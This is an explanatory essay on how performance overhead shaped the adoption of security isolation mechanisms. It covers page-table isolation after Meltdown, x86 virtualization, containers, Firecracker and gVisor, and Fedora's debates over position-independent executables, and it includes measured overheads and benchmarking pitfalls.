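# How performance overhead decided the adoption of past security isolation mechanisms

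## What isolation costs, and why the default setting matters

In computer security, isolation means keeping one program, user or website from reading or changing what belongs to another. Nearly every isolation mechanism adds overhead, which is the extra time, memory, computing power or money that the protection uses. Engineers usually give it as a percentage of what the unprotected system uses. Some protections worked for years before vendors turned them on for everyone, and the usual explanation is that they slowed systems down. That explanation recurs in the histories of virtual machines, address randomization, web encryption, disk encryption on phones, the defences against the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws, process isolation in browsers, and risk checks on automated trading. It is often plausible, but testing it requires some knowledge of where overhead comes from, because the same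 protection can add almost no overhead to one program and a great deal to another.

### Processes, the kernel and page tables

A process is a running program together with the memory it uses. The kernel is the core of the operating system and has full control of the machine, so whoever takes over the kernel controls every process. An ordinary process has no direct access to the disk or the network, so it must make a system call to read a file. The processor switches from the program's code to kernel code to read the file, then switches back.

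Each process also has its own address space, a private numbering of memory. Linux Journal's *Address Space Isolation and the Linux Kernel* describes virtual memory as a mapping of the hardware's real addresses into one continuous range, which also lets a system create address spaces that only certain processes can reach. The page table holds this mapping, recording where each block (or "page") of a process's memory is stored and who may read or write it. Page-table lookups are slow, so the processor keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). Gruss, Hansen and Gregg (2018) note in *Kernel Isolation* that the TLB has hundreds of entries on modern processors. When the processor switches page tables, it generally must discard some or all of those entries, and the program runs slowly until the cache refills.

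A crossing is any passage over a protected boundary, and a system call is a very common kind. A crossing in a program's inner loop, the short sequence of steps the program repeats most often, adds overhead at every repetition.

### The forms overhead takes

Latency is the time one operation takes from start to finish. Throughput is the number of operations a system completes in a given time. One can change without the other. For example, a check that adds five milliseconds to each web request increases latency, but throughput may stay the same if the server works on other requests in the meantime.

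Memory is a third overhead, and it varies widely between protections. According to the Linux kernel documentation, page-table isolation, which gives the kernel and ordinary programs separate page tables, uses an extra 4 kilobytes per process plus nearly 2 megabytes for the whole machine, which few server owners would notice. Other protections can double the memory a program needs, according to Szekeres, Payer and colleagues in *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), a 2013 survey of defences against memory corruption. They judged that for most applications even this was much less of a problem than lost speed.

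Isolation also costs money, usually as a result of its other overheads. A company whose servers already run at full load and lose 5% of their throughput must buy roughly 5% more servers. Human attention is harder to price. People have to adapt old code, tune slow cases, investigate false alarms and respond to security prompts, and speed benchmarks don't measure that work.

### Crossings per second times cost per crossing

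Suppose a program makes *r* crossings in each second of its work, and a protection adds *c* seconds to every crossing. Each second of work then takes an extra *r* × *c* seconds. In words:

share of time lost = crossings per second × cost per crossing

Take a cost of one microsecond, a millionth of a second. A program that mostly computes, and makes 1,000 system calls per second, loses 0.001 of its time, or 0.1%. A busy database or network proxy that makes 300,000 calls per second loses 0.3, or 30%. The protection and the machine are identical in the two cases. (Strictly, 30% more time per job means about 23% fewer jobs per second, since 1 ÷ 1.3 is 0.77. At small overheads the two figures are nearly the same.)

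Measurements fit this calculation quite well. Page-table isolation is a good test because it adds work at every entry to and exit from the kernel. Gregg (2018), in *KPTI/KAISER Meltdown Initial Performance Regressions*, measured the slowdown on Linux servers while working at Netflix, and Gruss and colleagues later published more figures. Dividing each slowdown by the crossing rate gives the implied time added by one crossing.

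| Workload | Crossings per second per processor | Slowdown | Implied cost per crossing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test program at the rate of Netflix's busiest databases (Gruss and colleagues) | 50,000 | 2.6% | 0.5 microseconds |
| The same, on a processor that can keep TLB entries across a switch | 50,000 | 1.1% | 0.2 microseconds |
| MySQL database benchmark (Gregg) | 75,000 | 5% | 0.7 microseconds |
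| Application under a stress test (Gregg) | 237,000 | 25% | 1.1 microseconds |
| Test program that does almost nothing but make system calls (Gruss and colleagues) | over 10 million | over 800% | about 0.8 microseconds |

The crossing rate varies two-hundredfold here and the cost per crossing only about fivefold, so the rate explains most of the spread.

The overhead per crossing still varies. According to the Linux kernel documentation, changing page tables takes on the order of a hundred processor cycles, once on entering the kernel and once on leaving it. On a 3 GHz processor, that comes to about 0.07 microseconds, a fraction of any figure in the table. Much of the rest comes after the program returns from the kernel, because the TLB has been emptied. A program that touches a lot of memory between crossings has more to reload, so it loses more time on each one. Gregg had predicted a loss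 of under 12% for the stress test but measured 25%, and he traced the whole loss to page-table lookups.

The crossing rate also depends on how the software does the task. MariaDB Foundation's *MyISAM and KPTI* reports that the Meltdown fix badly slowed table scans under the MyISAM storage engine. Under another engine, which has its own page cache, the largest scan took 6.34 seconds without the fix and 6.30 seconds with it. Within days of the first measurements, PostgreSQL developers were discussing whether their database could make fewer system calls. Gregg expected Netflix's systems to lose between 0.1% and 6% of their performance, and thought tuning would bring the loss below 2%. A quoted overhead therefore applies to a particular protection, program and time, and engineers can often lower it once they have a reason to.

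### How benchmarks hide or inflate the cost

Lost throughput can badly understate overhead. *Systems Benchmarking Crimes*, by the operating-systems researcher Heiser, gives the example of a modified network system that handles 10% less traffic while its processor load rises from 60% to 100%. The fair measure of overhead is processor time per unit of data, which is load divided by throughput. It rises from 0.60 (0.60 ÷ 1.00) to 1.11 (1.00 ÷ 0.90), an increase of 85%, whereas lost throughput alone would put the overhead at 10%. Throughput fell so little because the processor had idle time for most of the extra work, and an owner who had other uses for that time would lose it. On a lightly loaded server, a protection with high overhead may not reduce throughput at all.

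Heiser also lists arithmetic errors. Some researchers describe a rise in overhead from 6% to 13% as "7%", although it more than doubled. In one published paper, a system call went from 0.39 to 2.28 microseconds, nearly six times as long, but the authors called this a slowdown of 82.89%, an error they later corrected.

Benchmarking flaws are common in papers on security defences. A 2019 *SoK* survey by van der Kouwe, Heiser and colleagues checked 50 such papers from the four leading security conferences against a list of 22 flaws. The papers had five flaws each on average, and only one had none. Of the papers that used a standard suite of test programs, 69% left some programs out without a proper reason, often those likely to slow down most. Half of the papers from 2015 measured running time but ignored memory use and other overheads. The survey found no evidence of deliberate cheating, but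 it reported that reviewers commonly suspect that pressure to publish leads researchers to do whatever it takes to get overhead below an accepted threshold.

Benchmarks can also overstate the overhead of isolation. The 800% slowdown in the table is real, but it applies to empty system calls, and hardly any useful program does nothing but make those. Freund (2018), in *heads up*, warned PostgreSQL developers that his test of the Meltdown fix probably overstated the loss in practice. The test used connections inside a single machine, which have less overhead than a real network, so the overhead added by the fix was a larger share of the total time.

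Measured overhead depends most on the choice of test programs, and the same suite can show high overhead for one kind of isolation and hardly any for another. Programs that only compute rarely enter the kernel, and Gruss and colleagues found them mostly unaffected by page-table isolation. Those same programs slow down the most under a protection that inserts checks into a program's own code, because programs busy with disks and networks spend much of their time in the kernel, where the inserted checks don't run.

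### Defaults, and who pays

Most users never learn that a given protection exists, so the default setting largely determines how many of them have it. For example, Microsoft introduced SEHOP, a check that blocks one way of hijacking a Windows program, in Windows Vista SP1 and Windows Server 2008. In 2009, Microsoft described support in Windows 7 for opting in one program at a time. To opt in, someone has to know about the check, decide that a program needs it and turn it on. Careful administrators do this, but the people they might most want to protect generally don't.

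Microsoft's bug bounties give some idea of how much a default matters. Its *Mitigation Bypass and Bounty for Defense Terms* (2013) offered researchers up to $100,000 for a qualifying flaw in a default component of Hyper-V, the company's virtual-machine software, and up to $15,000 for one in a non-default component. The terms don't explain the gap, but the obvious reason is that a flaw in a default component exposes more customers.

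Overhead is also harder to judge when a protection is on by default. An administrator who opts in can test one workload first and leave the protection off if it slows that workload too much. A vendor who changes the default imposes the protection on programs that make 1,000 calls per second and programs that make 300,000, and can expect to hear mostly from the owners of the latter. An average overhead of 1% may therefore be a poor guide to how the change will be received.

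The party that pays for the overhead is often not the one an attack would hurt. Suppose a protection costs a server operator $100,000 a year in extra machines and saves its customers $1 million a year in expected losses. The protection is worth having, but the operator has little reason to buy it unless customers, courts or regulators make it bear some of those losses. The operator also has to pay for the machines every month, while the attack may never come. An operator who calls such a protection too slow can be sincere, even if the objection comes mainly from having to pay for a protection that benefits others.

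### The 10% rule

Szekeres and colleagues wrote that techniques with an overhead above roughly 10% tend not to gain wide adoption in production. They added that some people wanted the average below 5%, and pointed to the rules of the BlueHat Prize. Microsoft (2011) opened that contest on 3 August 2011 to find new ways of blocking attacks on memory bugs, with a first prize of $200,000. Microsoft's judging slides gave 30% of the marks to practicality, 30% to robustness and 40% to impact. The practicality criteria included low overhead, with "no more than 5%" processor and memory overhead as an example. They also required that existing applications keep working, that usability not suffer, and that the solution be reasonable to develop, test and deploy. These criteria are good evidence of what one large vendor wanted in 2011, but little evidence of what vendors in general went on to adopt.

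The evidence for 10% is a comparison of 14 protections against memory corruption, mostly on processor-bound test programs. Vendors had deployed four of the 14, and all four had an average overhead that rounds to zero. The other ten ranged from 5% to 116%. No deployed protection had an overhead of 3% or 8%, so a threshold of 2% would fit these data at least as well as one of 10%. The overheads came from the developers of each technique, who had used different machines and sometimes different programs, and Szekeres and colleagues called them rough estimates. Their best evidence is that most Linux distributions randomized the addresses of shared libraries, which added almost no overhead, but not the address of the main program, which would have slowed it by about 10% on 32-bit machines.

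The survey also lists conditions other than speed for wide use. A protection must not raise false alarms, since a needless crash is unacceptable in production. It must not require programmers to rewrite or annotate their source code. Protected programs must still run with old, unmodified binaries (programs and libraries already in machine form), and the protection must be able to treat each library separately. PointGuard, which scrambled the memory addresses a program stores, failed mainly because it was incompatible with existing source code and binaries. Szekeres and colleagues gave similar reasons why two other techniques were not widely adopted, even though they considered the average overheads of 10% and 16% low.

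Szekeres, Payer and colleagues loosened the rule further in a 2014 follow-up. They described any judgement of overhead as subjective, marked a technique as unacceptably slow only if it doubled the running time, and said that trouble with shared libraries kept some techniques out of use "despite their acceptable overhead". Van der Kouwe and colleagues call thresholds such as 5% fairly arbitrary. *CoKeMon* (2026), a design for monitoring the kernel, has reported overheads from 0% to 13% across three uses, so whether it meets the 10% rule depends on the use. The rule is a fair description of what happened to one family of defences by 2013, but it is weak as a general law of adoption. It is also based on processor-bound tests, which are the wrong tests for protections that add overhead at the kernel boundary.

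When a protection stays off, four things other than overhead may explain it. The first is compatibility, which is easily mistaken for a speed problem, as the memory defences show. The second is effort, because a protection that runs fast can still take years of engineering to fit into existing software. The third is the price of anything people must buy before they can use the protection, such as a licence, a certificate or a newer processor. The fourth is the lack of a visible threat, since few organizations will accept even a 1% loss of performance to stop an attack they believe nobody is making.

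The order of events helps to tell these apart. If vendors switched a protection on soon after its overhead fell, and little else had changed, overhead was probably the obstacle. If the overhead had already been low for years, the obstacle was probably something else. If a protection spread while it was still slow, a threat, a rule or a large customer probably outweighed the overhead. The evidence is rarely that clear, partly because engineers tend to speed up a protection after the decision to ship it, so a fall in overhead can be a result of adoption as well as a cause.

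## Virtual machines and containers

A virtual machine imitates a computer completely enough to run an ordinary operating system, called the guest. The physical machine is called the host. A program called the virtual machine monitor shares the host's processor, memory and devices among the guests. Virtual machines became common on ordinary servers while some workloads still ran at about half speed in them, which is some evidence against the view that overhead decides adoption.

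Virtual machines provide stronger isolation than processes because each has its own kernel. An attacker who takes over one guest's kernel still has to find a flaw in the virtual machine monitor or the hardware to reach another guest.

### Trap-and-emulate, and why x86 processors did not allow it

Popek and Goldberg set out three conditions for a virtual machine monitor in 1974, which *A Comparison of Software and Hardware Techniques for x86 Virtualization* (Adams and Agesen, 2006) summarizes. Fidelity means that software runs as it would on the real hardware, apart from timing. Performance means that the processor executes nearly all of the guest's instructions without help from the monitor. Safety means that the monitor manages all the hardware. A limit on overhead is therefore part of the definition. A program that imitated every instruction in software could isolate guests and still fail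 the performance condition.

The usual method in 1974 was trap-and-emulate. The monitor runs the guest's kernel directly on the processor, but with the low privileges of an ordinary program. Most instructions run at full speed. When the guest's kernel attempts a privileged operation, such as turning off interrupts (device signals that make the processor pause its current work), the processor traps, meaning it stops the guest and hands control to the monitor. The monitor makes the change to the guest's virtual processor, which is a record in memory, and lets the guest continue from the next instruction.

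The method works only if every such instruction traps. On x86 processors, the family in most PCs and servers, some did not. The standard example is *popf*, which loads a group of settings that includes the switch for interrupts. If the code running *popf* has low privileges, the processor leaves that switch unchanged and does not trap. A guest kernel that used *popf* to turn off interrupts would therefore continue as though it had succeeded, while the monitor kept delivering them. A guest could also read its privilege level from the processor and detect that it did not have full privileges.

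### Binary translation

In 1998 most engineers thought x86 virtualization impossible or impractical, according to Agesen, Garthwaite and colleagues (2010), in *The Evolution of an x86 Virtual Machine Monitor*, a history by VMware's own developers. An interpreter, which carries out each guest instruction in software, would have avoided the missing traps, but it could spend hundreds of real instructions on each guest instruction. VMware instead rewrote the guest kernel's machine code just before it ran:

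1. The translator reads machine code from the address that the guest is about to execute. It stops at the first jump, or after 12 instructions.
2. It copies most of the instructions unchanged, since the input and the output are both x86 code.
3. It replaces privileged instructions with short, safe sequences. "Turn off interrupts" becomes an instruction that clears one bit in the virtual processor's record.
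4. It replaces the jump at the end, because the copy sits at a different address from the original. The new jump leads back to the translator.
5. It stores the finished block in a cache, and the processor runs it. When the block ends, the translator prepares the next one and links the two, so that later passes go straight from block to block.

Ordinary programs inside the guest need no translation because they already run with low privileges. The overhead falls on kernel code, which usually accounts for less than half of the running time.

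Translation itself takes little time. Starting Windows XP and shutting it down again required translating about 960,000 blocks of code at 3 microseconds each, or roughly 3 seconds out of a minute. Some translated instructions ran faster than the originals. Adams and Agesen report that turning off interrupts took 60 processor cycles on a Pentium 4 but only a handful after translation.

Memory was harder to virtualize. The guest's kernel keeps page tables, but the addresses in them refer to the virtual machine's memory, not the host's. The monitor therefore builds a second set, called shadow page tables, that point to the host's memory, and the processor uses those. The monitor has to update the shadow tables whenever the guest changes its own. To detect these changes, it marks the guest's tables read-only, so that each write causes a trap. The translator then identifies the instructions that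 repeatedly cause these traps and replaces them with a direct call to the update code.

### Why the first hardware support was often slower

Intel began shipping x86 processors with support for virtualization in 2005, and AMD developed a similar design. Both added a guest mode, in which a guest's kernel can run with what looks like full privilege. When the guest does something that the monitor must handle, the processor performs an exit, in which it saves the guest's state, loads the monitor's state and starts running the monitor. An exit is a crossing, and Agesen and colleagues calculate its overhead in the same way, from how often exits happen and how long they take on average.

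Adams and Agesen compared VMware's software monitor, which translates the guest's code, with a new monitor built on Intel's hardware support. They ran 64-bit workloads on the same 3.8 GHz Pentium 4 workstation without virtualization and under each monitor. A standard suite of programs that mostly compute lost an average of 4% of its performance under the software monitor and 5% under the hardware one. Workloads that involved the guest's kernel slowed down much more.

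| Test | No virtualization | Software monitor | Hardware monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiling the Linux kernel (seconds) | 265 | 393 | 484 |
| Creating and ending 40,000 processes (seconds) | 6.0 | 36.9 | 106.4 |
| Apache web server on Linux (requests per second) | 2,202 | 985 | 845 |
| Apache web server on Windows (requests per second) | 803 | 429 | 538 |
| One system call (cycles) | 242 | 2,308 | 246 |
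| One page fault (cycles) | 1,093 | 3,927 | 11,242 |
| One change to a page table (cycles) | 1 | 391 | 12,733 |

The last row explains most of the others. The first hardware support did not cover page tables, so the new monitor still needed shadow tables, and every change to a guest's table forced an exit. Leaving the guest and returning took 4,340 cycles, over a microsecond, even if the monitor did no work in between. Starting and stopping Windows XP involved more than a million page-table changes. At 12,733 cycles each, these took about 3.4 seconds under the new monitor, compared with 0.1 seconds under the software monitor, which adapted to avoid the traps.

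Hardware virtualization was faster for guests that made many system calls but few page-table changes, such as Windows running Apache, because system calls no longer involved the monitor. The software monitor was faster for Apache on Linux, which changes page tables more often because it spreads its work over many processes, each with its own page tables.

VMware had an interest in this result because it sold the software. Adams and Agesen concede that they compared a recent hardware monitor with a mature product. They also disclose that their software monitor failed the safety condition on the test machine. The monitor occupied a reserved part of the guest's address space, normally protected by an x86 feature called segment limits, which Intel's processors lacked in 64-bit mode. AMD had also dropped segment limits but later restored them, partly to support virtualization. Intel never did,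 so VMware put safety ahead of speed and required hardware support for 64-bit guests on Intel machines, even though it was often slower.

### Nested page tables and direct access to devices

Exits soon became faster. Agesen and colleagues report that by 2010 a round trip took several hundred cycles, about a tenth of the original number. Removing exits helps more than speeding them up, and AMD and Intel removed those caused by memory management with a second round of hardware in 2007 and 2008.

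With nested page tables, the guest's kernel manages its own page tables, and the monitor keeps a separate table that maps the guest's physical addresses to the host's. On a TLB miss, when the processor has no cached translation for an address, the hardware walks both sets of tables. Page-table changes and process switches no longer need an exit, and the monitor no longer needs memory for shadow tables.

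Nested paging makes TLB misses slower. An ordinary lookup in a four-level page table takes up to four memory reads. In a guest, the processor must translate five guest addresses (those of the four tables and of the final page) at up to four reads each, and also read the guest's own four entries, for a total of up to 5 × 4 + 4 = 24 reads. Caching avoids many of them. In *Accelerating Two-Dimensional Page Walks for Virtualized Systems* (2008), AMD engineers Bhargava, Serebrin and colleagues improved guest performance by 15% to 38% by extending the processor's existing cache for such lookups.

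Agesen and colleagues found that nested paging usually improved performance and, just as important to them, reduced sudden performance collapses on particular workloads. Programs that stay in one address space, such as many Java servers, gained little speed. The remaining overhead shifted towards slower TLB misses. *Efficient Memory Virtualization*, by Gandhi, Basu and colleagues, quotes VMware engineers who in 2013 called these misses the largest part of the performance gap between native and virtual servers.

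Devices also cause frequent crossings. On Adams and Agesen's test machine, one instruction that reads from a device took 3,209 cycles natively and 15,826 under the hardware monitor, because it forced an exit. Batching reduces the number of exits. For example, VMware's virtual graphics card let the guest queue drawing commands in shared memory, usually without an exit until the queue was full. Pass-through goes further by giving a guest direct control of a physical device, or of a share of one. The device then does work that the monitor would otherwise do in software, and speed comes close to that of the bare machine. However, pass-through requires hardware that can be divided among all the guests, which becomes difficult when there are thousands.

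### Why companies accepted the overhead

Adams and Agesen wrote in 2006 that software monitors had already made x86 virtual machines widespread. So adoption came before nested paging and mostly before any hardware support. At the time, compiling a kernel took 48% longer in a virtual machine, and a busy web server could lose half its capacity.

Virtual machines appealed to companies mainly because they reduced the number of servers needed. Agesen and colleagues attribute VMware's success partly to timing, since x86 servers had become so powerful that most were underused. Suppose a company has ten servers, each busy 6% of the time. Their combined work would keep one machine busy 60% of the time, or 89% with the 48% overhead of the kernel compile, so one machine can replace all ten, provided it has enough memory. The company has accepted an overhead nearly five times the supposed 10% limit and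 cut its number of machines by 90%. Doing this without isolation would be difficult, because the ten servers might run different operating systems, and a crash in one must not stop the others. The company that bore the overhead also received the savings, which is not true of many protections.

This explanation comes from VMware's own engineers, who offer no customer survey and also mention talent, perseverance and luck. But the order of events supports their account. Intel and AMD added virtualization hardware after VMware had shown there was a market for it, so the fall in overhead was at least partly a result of adoption.

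Overhead still mattered in extreme cases. Agesen and colleagues point out that an interpreter would have been too slow for wide use, and no plausible saving on servers would make up for a hundredfold slowdown. Below that level, compatibility often mattered more than speed. Paravirtualization, which modifies the guest's operating system to cooperate with the monitor, gave better performance with a simpler monitor. But it could not run old or proprietary systems that nobody outside the vendor could modify, including Windows, which many companies used on their servers.

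### Containers: less isolation, less overhead

A container is a group of ordinary processes that the kernel keeps apart from the rest of the machine. On Linux, namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the group can see, and control groups limit how much memory and processor time it can use. A filter can also block some system calls. Containers have no guest kernel to start or hold in memory, so they start quickly and many fit on one machine.

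However, containers share the host's kernel, so a flaw in that kernel can expose all of them. *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines* (Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift, 2020) notes that Docker, the best-known container system, by default blocked only 44 of Linux's roughly 350 system calls. A stricter filter would be safer but would break more programs. This weaker isolation adds very little overhead. In the same study, a network round trip took 149 microseconds from a container and 146 from the host.

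The spread of containers is better evidence than the spread of virtual machines that performance overhead decided adoption, because users chose a weaker boundary that was faster and cheaper. But Docker also gave developers a convenient way to package a program with its libraries, which many would have wanted regardless of speed. And users generally kept the stronger boundary. In 2018 Container Journal's *AWS Adds MicroVMs for Containers and Serverless Computing Frameworks* reported that most containers ran inside virtual machines for isolation. A company could use containers to separate its own programs from each other and a virtual machine to separate them from other customers' programs.

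Cloud providers facing much the same overheads disagreed about whether customers needed to be separated by virtual machines. Amazon's Lambda service, which opened in 2014, runs short pieces of customers' code, called functions, on demand. At first, it put each customer's functions in containers inside a virtual machine reserved for that customer. Microsoft's Azure, according to Anjali and colleagues, ran different customers' functions in separate containers on one shared kernel. According to Amazon Science's *How AWS's Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020), Amazon deliberately accepted the computational overhead of traditional virtual machines because containers did not isolate customers strongly enough.

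### Firecracker

Lambda's designers eventually found the overhead of virtual machines too high. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the accepted view as a choice between virtual machines, with strong security and high overhead, and containers, with weaker security and little overhead. The designers called this choice unacceptable for a public cloud provider and built a virtual machine monitor to avoid it.

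Memory overhead was a problem for Amazon's Lambda because the functions it had to isolate were small. A function may use as little as 128 megabytes of memory, so a server with a terabyte can hold about 8,000 of them. *Firecracker* (2020) reports tests in which QEMU, a widely used general-purpose virtual machine monitor, added 131 megabytes for each virtual machine. That is under 1% of a 16-gigabyte virtual machine, but it more than doubles the memory needed for the smallest functions. With 8,000 of them, the overhead alone would fill the server's memory. Memory makes up about 40% of the capital cost of a typical server, so Amazon would have paid for this overhead directly.

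Amazon had promised that Lambda would run any Linux program without changes. This ruled out isolation methods with less overhead, such as using a JavaScript engine to separate many small programs within one process. So Amazon kept hardware virtualization, through the KVM component of the Linux kernel, and replaced QEMU with Firecracker, a much smaller monitor. Its engineers started from a monitor that Google had written for Chrome OS and removed more than half of the code. Firecracker has no BIOS (the built-in software that starts a normal PC), no PCI bus, and no support for USB, video or sound. It cannot move a running virtual machine to another server or start Windows. It has about 50,000 lines of code in Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors, compared with more than 1.4 million lines in QEMU. A separate program, the jailer, confines each Firecracker process in case an attacker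 breaks out of the guest.

*Firecracker* reports that the resulting microVMs reach the customer's code in under 125 milliseconds and add less than 5 megabytes of memory each, and that one server can create up to 150 of them per second. The comparison with QEMU measured 3 megabytes per microVM, so 8,000 of them need 24 gigabytes, a little over 2% of the server's memory. Amazon has run Lambda on Firecracker since 2018, and some sandboxes for AI agents now use microVMs too. Because most functions are idle most of the time, the old saving from consolidation returned on a smaller scale. In production, Amazon has promised customers up to ten times the processor time and memory that a server has.

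Disk access remained slow in Firecracker, which managed about 13,000 operations per second on hardware capable of more than 340,000 reads, under 4% of the maximum. Pass-through, which gives virtual machines direct access to hardware, would have closed most of that gap, but the available hardware could not serve thousands of short-lived machines. The designers' conference slides, *Lightweight Virtualization for Serverless Applications* (2020), list moving disk and network work onto hardware as a future task. Amazon put Firecracker into service despite the severe disk slowdown, presumably because Lambda functions depend much more on quick starts and low memory use than on heavy disk traffic.

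Benchmarks could also hide the disk problem. Anjali and colleagues found that Firecracker wrote files much faster than the bare host, but only because the version they tested did not force the data onto the disk.

### gVisor

Google's gVisor puts a second kernel, called the Sentry, between a program and the host. The Sentry runs as an ordinary process, intercepts the program's system calls and handles most of them itself. In the version that Anjali and colleagues describe, the Sentry supported 237 system calls but could make only 53 different system calls to the host. A separate process opens files for the Sentry, so an attacker who takes over the Sentry still has no direct access to the disk.

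Anjali and colleagues ran the same tests on plain Linux, in a Linux container, in gVisor and in Firecracker, using servers connected by a 10-gigabit network link.

| | System calls allowed to the host | Network round trip (microseconds) | Lines of host kernel code used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Linux | about 350 | 146 | 63,163 |
| Linux container | all but 44 | 149 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53 | 319 | 91,161 |
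| Firecracker | 36 | 371 | 77,392 |

Pure computation ran at about the same speed on every system tested. Firecracker had the longest network round trip, because each packet passes through two kernels, but its bandwidth matched the host's. A single gVisor instance reached only 0.8 gigabits per second, which the study attributes to the Sentry's less optimized network code. Users could raise this to 3 gigabits by letting gVisor use the host's network code, but this required permitting 15 more system calls. Google's engineers were also making the Sentry faster. Its network performance had risen by nearly 800% since a release in March 2019, less than a year before the tested version.

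Making fewer calls to the host did not always save time. In a test that repeatedly requested memory, the container called the host's memory-mapping function more than a million times and gVisor called it only 5,382 times, because the Sentry obtains memory from the host in large pieces. But gVisor was the slowest of the four when the program requested small amounts, because the Sentry had to do the bookkeeping for every request.

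The last column of the table shows that gVisor caused slightly more of the host kernel's code to run than a container did, even though the Sentry is meant to keep programs away from that kernel. Anjali and colleagues treat the amount of kernel code run as only a hint about security, because an attacker can't necessarily exploit every line that runs, and gVisor leaves an attacker far fewer system calls to try.

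The other objection to a rewritten kernel is that it may not be compatible with existing software. When Amazon turned off hyperthreading, which runs two streams of instructions on one processor core, it exposed two bugs in a common web library and one in its own code. Agache and colleagues concluded that reimplementing parts of the operating system would have caused worse problems. A microVM avoids that risk by running a real Linux kernel.

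## Address space randomization and position-independent programs

Virtual machines and containers limit what a program can reach, but an attacker who sends the program data that triggers a memory bug can take it over and gain whatever access it has. Address space layout randomization (ASLR) makes such attacks harder by loading the parts of a program at unpredictable addresses. Operating systems began to randomize libraries and data in the early 2000s, but on several major Linux systems most main executables stayed at fixed addresses until 2015 or later. Developers usually gave performance overhead as the reason.

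### How randomization makes an attacker guess

A classic attack starts with a buffer overflow, in which a program copies outside data into a block of memory without checking the length, and the surplus overwrites whatever comes next. On the stack, which holds the data of functions in progress, the surplus can overwrite the return address, where the processor continues when a function ends. Attackers used to send their own machine code and point the return address at it. Stumpf (2015), an OpenBSD developer, explains in *Converting OpenBSD to PIE* that operating systems blocked this by ensuring that no region of memory was both writable and executable.

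Attackers then began to reuse code that was already in memory. In return-oriented programming, they search a program and its libraries for "gadgets", short runs of instructions that end in a return. The overflow writes a list of gadget addresses onto the stack. Each gadget performs a small operation, and its return sends the processor to the next gadget. Tools automate the search, but the attacker still has to know the addresses in advance, which is easy when every copy of a program loads at the same place.

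Under ASLR the operating system picks new base addresses when it starts a program. A gadget's offset within a library stays the same, but the attacker doesn't know where the library begins, and a wrong guess usually crashes the program. 32-bit Linux had only 16 bits of randomness, or 65,536 possible positions, according to a 2012 report by Payer, *Too much PIE is bad for performance*. An attacker who could make ten attempts per second, with a new layout each time, would need under two hours on average. A 64-bit address space has room for many more positions.

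### Why the main program stayed at a fixed address

Moving the stack and the heap (the memory a program requests while it runs) adds little overhead, because programs already reach both through addresses they receive at run time. Shared libraries were also easy to move. Different programs load them in different combinations, so compilers had long built them as position-independent code, which works at any address. OpenBSD, a free, security-focused operating system, began randomizing library locations in November 2003.

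The operating system loads a main program into an empty address space, so a compiler could assume a fixed address and write that address directly into the instructions. To randomize the main program's location too, developers have to recompile it as a position-independent executable (PIE). The GNU compiler tools, which most Linux systems use, gained support for PIE in 2003.

The overhead comes from finding the program's own data. A fixed program can load a variable from a known address, but a position-independent one has to load it from a set distance, such as 4,000 bytes, past a reference address. On 32-bit x86, an instruction can't use its own position as the reference address, so the compiler keeps that address in a register, one of the few storage slots inside the processor. Six or seven of the eight registers can normally hold a program's values, and PIE reduces that to five or six.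 If an inner loop needs more values than these registers can hold, the processor must keep moving some of them to memory and back.

The 64-bit version of x86 has 16 registers, 15 of them usable. Its instructions can refer to data by distance from the instruction itself, so PIE needs no extra register. Some overhead remains because the program must look up the addresses of many variables in a table, as a developer pointed out in Fedora's *Consider guideline for long running or security sensitive apps to require PIE*.

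### What the overhead was

Payer, who later co-wrote the survey behind the 10% rule, compiled 19 programs from SPEC CPU2006, a standard suite of processor-bound tests, with and without PIE. On 32-bit x86, the programs together took 10.12% longer to run with PIE. The geometric mean, which gives each program equal weight, rose by 9.4%. A chess program slowed the most, taking 26% longer. Seven programs slowed by more than 10% and four by less than 2%. Results were similar at a lower level of compiler optimization, with an average increase of 10.4% and a geometric mean increase of 9.7%. Payer attributed most of the overhead to the lost register.

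A quick 64-bit test on the same machine found an average slowdown of 3.61% and a geometric mean of 2.34%. It used the suite's small "test" inputs, so it is weaker evidence than the 32-bit figures. The security developer who writes as Solar Designer (2014) doubted these numbers because he had seen no slowdown after hand-editing 64-bit assembly code to use relative addresses. He asked whether the compiler or the test was at fault.

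The 32-bit average also overstated what most users would have lost. The compression program bzip2 ran 17% slower in Payer's test. But as Stumpf points out, the bzip2 that people install does all its compression in a shared library that is already position-independent, so compiling the small main program as PIE has no effect on its speed. Users had accepted the overhead in libraries for years, without complaint or without knowing about it.

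Developers of Fedora, a Linux distribution sponsored by Red Hat, collected more 64-bit measurements during two debates about making PIE the default. Dhiru Kholia, posting as halfie, opened the first debate in 2013 with *Using PIE by default on AMD64* and tested ordinary applications. Jakub Jelinek, a Red Hat compiler engineer who had helped design PIE, looked for programs that it would slow down. In the second debate, Jelinek (2015) reported how long it took to build the GCC compiler with a PIE version of itself.

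| Workload on 64-bit x86 | Slowdown with PIE |
|---|---|
| Artificial loop calling 100 tiny functions (Jelinek) | 21% |
| SPEC CPU2006 with small inputs (Payer) | 3.6% |
| Two chess programs and gzip (halfie) | 2% to 3.5% |
| Building the GCC compiler (Jelinek) | 2.1% |
| Encoding audio with LAME and FLAC (halfie) | none measurable |

One of the chess programs was Sjeng, a version of which had the 26% loss in Payer's 32-bit test. Jelinek also measured overheads beyond running time. The system had to fill in 75,803 addresses when starting the PIE build of the compiler, compared with 190 for the ordinary build, and each running copy used about 1 megabyte more memory.

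Few people had measured the overhead of position-independent executables (PIE). Böck (2014) complained on a security mailing list that everyone cited performance as the reason for leaving PIE off, but that he could find nobody who had benchmarked it. Payer had done so two years earlier. In Böck's own test, converting a video took 1.4% longer with PIE.

### Fedora's votes in 2013 and 2015

Fedora already required PIE for programs that ran with high privileges or for long periods. But many packagers ignored the rule, as Kholia had shown in an earlier ticket, *Expanding the list of "Hardened Packages"*. The PostgreSQL database, for example, met the criteria but lacked PIE. Kholia then proposed making PIE the default for all 64-bit packages, with a list of exceptions.

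Jelinek called this "a really very bad idea". He argued that the overhead was serious and the benefit small for programs not already on the protected list. He also thought ASLR mattered less on 64-bit systems because functions there receive their first six arguments in registers, which an overflow can't set directly. Miloslav Trmač, another Red Hat developer, later replied that attackers routinely use gadgets to load those registers. The Fedora Engineering Steering Committee asked for examples of real packages that would suffer, and in May 2013 it rejected the proposal five to two. Committee members later described Jelinek's objections as decisive.

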